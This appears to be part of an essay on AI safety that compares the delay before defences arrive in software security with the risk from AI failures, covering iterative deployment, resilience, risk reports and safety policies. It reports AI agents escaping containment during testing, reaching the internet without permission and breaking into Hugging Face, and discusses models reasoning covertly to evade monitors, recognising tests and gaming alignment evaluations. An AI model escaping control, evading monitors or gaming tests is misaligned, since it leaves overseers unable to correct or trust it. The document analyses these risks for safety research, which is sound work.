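| Chance that a failure is fatal (p) | 8-year lag | 1-year lag | 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 45% | 90% | 98% |
| 5% | 2% | 61% | 88% |

Windows users waited about eight years for canaries, while OpenAI took about three months to put its instruction hierarchy into a product. The risk depends only on the product of the three numbers, so halving the lag helps as much as halving the number of failures. Even the best result for an eight-year lag leaves an 8% chance of a fatal failure, which is a lot if the failure means extinction.

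The formula relies on three doubtful assumptions: that the failures are independent, that r and p stay constant, and that a complete fix arrives at the end of the lag.

More capable systems can probably do more damage, so p is likely to rise. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the chance of surviving an eight-year lag falls from 92% to under 3%, while the chance of surviving a three-month lag barely changes. A long lag is therefore much more dangerous when capabilities are growing, even if the first failures are almost harmless.

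AI failures may also share a cause, since every copy of a model has the same weights. Suppose p is the same for all of them, and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Averaging the chances of surviving eight years under each value gives 47%, whereas putting the average p into the formula gives only 13%. Shared causes of this kind therefore improve the odds of survival. But surviving the first year would raise the probability that p is 0.1% from 50% to only 62%, so a year without disaster would be weak evidence of safety.

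Most browser and operating system mitigations were partial fixes. If p is 5% and a defence arrives after three months but prevents only nine failures in ten, the chance of surviving the full eight years is about 60%. A complete fix after the same delay would raise it to 88%. If the first serious failure is likely to be fatal, the defence has to exist before it happens.

### Learning from weaker systems

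In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's point that there will be a first critical try, but argues that developers can learn about alignment before it. Researchers can produce small but real versions of the failures they fear, with almost no chance of a fatal one, and find out which methods detect or prevent them. For example, one team can train a weak model to conceal a goal, and another can try to uncover it.

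This is a good reason to doubt that the invention lag must begin with a disaster. Control-flow integrity, for instance, came before return-oriented programming.

Christiano also concedes that nothing forces developers to solve alignment before they go ahead. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but changes the scientific problem less. The security record suggests that this concession is important, because companies left several good defences unused for years. An AI developer could have a working safeguard, tested on weaker models, and still not have installed it when it was needed.

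OpenAI makes a related argument for releasing its models in steps. Its update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025) lists "iterative deployment" among the foundations of its safety framework, and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains why. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) to arrive at a single moment, but now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. If so, OpenAI argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that small steps should produce small failures, and that millions of users will find problems that no laboratory would think to test for.

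The argument is strongest for models that run on the developer's own servers, where a fix can reach every user at once. But it requires developers to learn the lesson of each step before they take the next, and that is becoming difficult. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. OpenAI published its revised containment measures 176 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission. At METR's rate, task length would roughly triple in that time. Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, but the comparison suggests that developers can learn lessons more than one generation of models late.

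Releasing products gradually would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in either, because the agents escaped during testing. Eighteen months earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had explained why testing before release is not enough.

### Making society more resilient

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed resilience as the main answer to uncertain AI risks. They would strengthen society so that it can absorb and recover from failures, including ones nobody predicted. The formula's p depends on the world as well as on the AI system. An agent that can break into any hospital is much less dangerous if hospitals have secure software and working backups. Unlike a developer's own safeguards, resilience also protects people from models whose weights anyone can download.

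In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restate the case after the Hugging Face break-in. They object to treating an agent outside its developers' control as inherently catastrophic, a view they think assumes an endless list of risks. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They also propose investing more in control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do, whatever its goals. They think known control methods would have prevented the break-in.

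The incidents also support what Kapoor and Narayanan call the continuity hypothesis, because the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

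Relying on resilience still has two problems. Defences that depend on many separate owners have had the worst coverage. Most PC firmware, for example, still lacks canaries. A programme to protect every hospital, laboratory and power company could also easily take longer than developing several new generations of AI.

A list of specific dangers can also miss one. A defender in 2016 who listed the known ways to attack a browser would probably have left out Spectre. Bostrom's list of ways for humanity to go extinct includes a category for "something unforeseen". Resilience can still help against unforeseen dangers, because backups and spare capacity work against many kinds of disaster, but only if enough people and institutions survive to rebuild.

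### Do early failures resemble later ones?

The arguments of Christiano, OpenAI, and Kapoor and Narayanan all depend on lessons from early failures applying to later, more dangerous ones. The security record provides a rough test of whether they do.

| Earlier failure | Later failure | Did the earlier lesson help? |
|---|---|---|
| Return-to-libc, 1997 | Return-oriented programming, 2007 | Partly. Address randomization made both harder |
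| Overflow into a "logged in" marker in early Unix | Modern data-only attacks | Little. The danger was known, but ordinary data is still poorly protected |
| Timing attacks on the kernel's location, from 2013 | Meltdown, 2018 | Yes. KAISER was designed for the earlier attacks and blocked Meltdown |
| Memory corruption in browsers | Spectre, 2018 | Partly. Site isolation helped, but fixing memory bugs did not |
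| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, May to July 2026 | A research model reaches the internet, September 2026 | Partly. The improved monitoring worked, but the isolation failed |

KAISER is the most encouraging case because researchers invented the defence in response to a minor leak, but that warning was not enough to make vendors adopt it.

The closest evidence for AI comes from only two failures, both at OpenAI and a few months apart. OpenAI improved its monitors after the first, and the improved monitors caught the second far sooner.

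The security precedent might not transfer to a model that tries to avoid the monitors. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a common view among AI safety researchers that agents will learn to reason covertly as they improve. If so, visible failures could become rarer either because models are safer or because they are better at concealment. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the public did not learn how serious OpenAI's July incident was until August. The agents in that incident made little effort to hide, so their discovery is weak evidence of how quickly anyone would catch agents that did.

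To test more directly whether early failures are a good guide to later ones, researchers could build monitors using only the failures of one generation of models, then train models from the next generation to misbehave covertly and count how many the monitors catch. If the share stayed high over several generations, early failures would be a good guide. If it dropped sharply between two generations, the warnings from earlier models might stop being useful with little notice. The result would still depend on whether deliberately trained misbehaviour resembles the kind that develops by accident.

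### Low risk because of limited ability

The most detailed public arguments about current risk come from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made a longer case covering newer models.

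For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

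In the formula's terms, p was low because the models were not capable of doing enough damage. That reason matters more than the rating itself, because capability is what AI companies are working hardest to increase, and the reason will stop applying as models improve. Before then, the evidence for alignment or for safeguards has to become strong enough to justify a low p instead, and METR did not think it was close to that.

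In its report, Anthropic calls severe unknown misalignment across most situations "very unlikely" in its models. If such misalignment did exist, however, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would leave less warning.

METR's review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its next assessment, of AI's role in speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review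 of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its "very low" rating.

Outsiders have trouble checking these judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. That was rarely necessary with a defence like StackGuard, because strangers could discuss its weaknesses within a day.

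### Where the comparison with software security breaks down

Most software mitigations work by making attacks more expensive. A criminal who cannot afford a browser exploit may turn to phishing, and a spyware company may raise its prices. An AI agent with a harmful goal may not respond to higher costs as they do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept going for days without improving their scores. Defences that rely on attackers giving up could therefore be less effective against a persistent agent, especially one that can run many copies of itself.

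But developers have powers over a model that Apple never had over NSO Group. They can read much of its written reasoning, test it thousands of times, retrain it and switch it off. These are large advantages as long as the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Another limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Another difference is that a software lag usually starts when somebody publishes a technique. Nobody can publish a harmful tendency that a model has not yet acted on, so the invention lag may not start until the tendency has caused damage. The closest equivalents in software are zero-day attacks, which Bilge and Dumitras looked for in old records. A developer can search its own records for a harmful tendency in the same way, but only after somebody has worked out what to look for.

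A model's faults are also harder to locate than a missing length check, which an engineer can correct in a particular line of code and then test. The model's tendencies are spread across billions of numbers adjusted during training. Retraining on known failures might remove a tendency, or it might only teach the model to behave well in situations like the ones in the training. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game tests of alignment.

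These differences probably make the invention lag longer for AI and the shipping lag shorter, which fits the short AI record so far. The eight-year lag in Windows is therefore not a good reason to assume the same lag for AI. The Windows case better shows that a known defence still has to be deployed.

### Policies that put the defence first

Several policies are meant to have a defence ready before a dangerous system exists, or at least to reduce the number of failures while people build that defence.

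| Policy | Part of the delay it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required at a capability threshold | Shipping lag, which it aims to cut to zero | It cannot supply a defence nobody has invented |
| Safety cases | The start of the invention lag, by looking for false assumptions before they cause a failure | Nobody can be sure of having found every assumption |
| Staged release | Exposure during the lag | It does not cover failures inside the company |
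| Pauses | Exposure during the lag, and time for invention | Other developers may continue |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI will not deploy a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Critical requirement matters more for a failure that could happen in a laboratory. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation.

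In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was also rewriting the framework that sets this threshold. The company's later controls were stricter in several ways, but a company that can revise its own threshold as a model approaches it can also loosen that threshold.

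A threshold only puts the defence first if the company notices that a model is approaching it and stops when the defence is not ready. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show that noticing can be hard. Stopping is hard for commercial reasons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the mitigations for them. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but the change also removes the part of the policy that would apply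 during the invention lag.

An exploit class begins with a false assumption, and developers have to write down their assumptions in a safety case. OpenAI's safety case for its September training run included the assumption that failed, so a team could have tried to break that assumption before the run. Testing assumptions this way could start the search for a defence before any real failure.

*Summary and comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* calls Anthropic's 2025 report the first document like a safety case that a developer had made for a model. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 to make such documentation compulsory. It has described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

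Cotra doubts that outsiders can verify such arguments yet. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims are too general to prove or disprove. Cotra wants companies and independent investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence first. This seems right, since an audit of a vague claim could create false confidence, much as Ren feared an imperfect canary would.

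Waymo is the standard example of staged release. According to *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026), the company spent more than a decade on driverless cars before opening its service to the public, starting with safety drivers in sunny suburbs of Phoenix. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Society could survive each crash, and the cars could not persuade anyone to let them leave the permitted area.

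Project Glasswing used a staged release to give defenders a powerful model before attackers had one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders a temporary advantage. That advantage gives them time to patch software, but it helps less against a failure of the model itself, because such a failure reaches the developer's own staff and tests first.

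**Pauses.** A pause reduces r, the number of failures a year, while engineers work on a defence. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were short but gave it time to tighten network restrictions and improve monitoring. The search for a general defence against prompt injection has already taken more than four years. A pause that covered such an invention lag would have to last years, and nobody could say in advance when it would end.

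A company that pauses alone also bears the whole burden of pausing, while everyone shares the benefit. Bostrom warned in 2002 that markets may undersupply protection against existential risks for this reason. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from the news site ai-today.org, describes a proposed remedy in which developers would agree on successive thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or the requirements for passing it.
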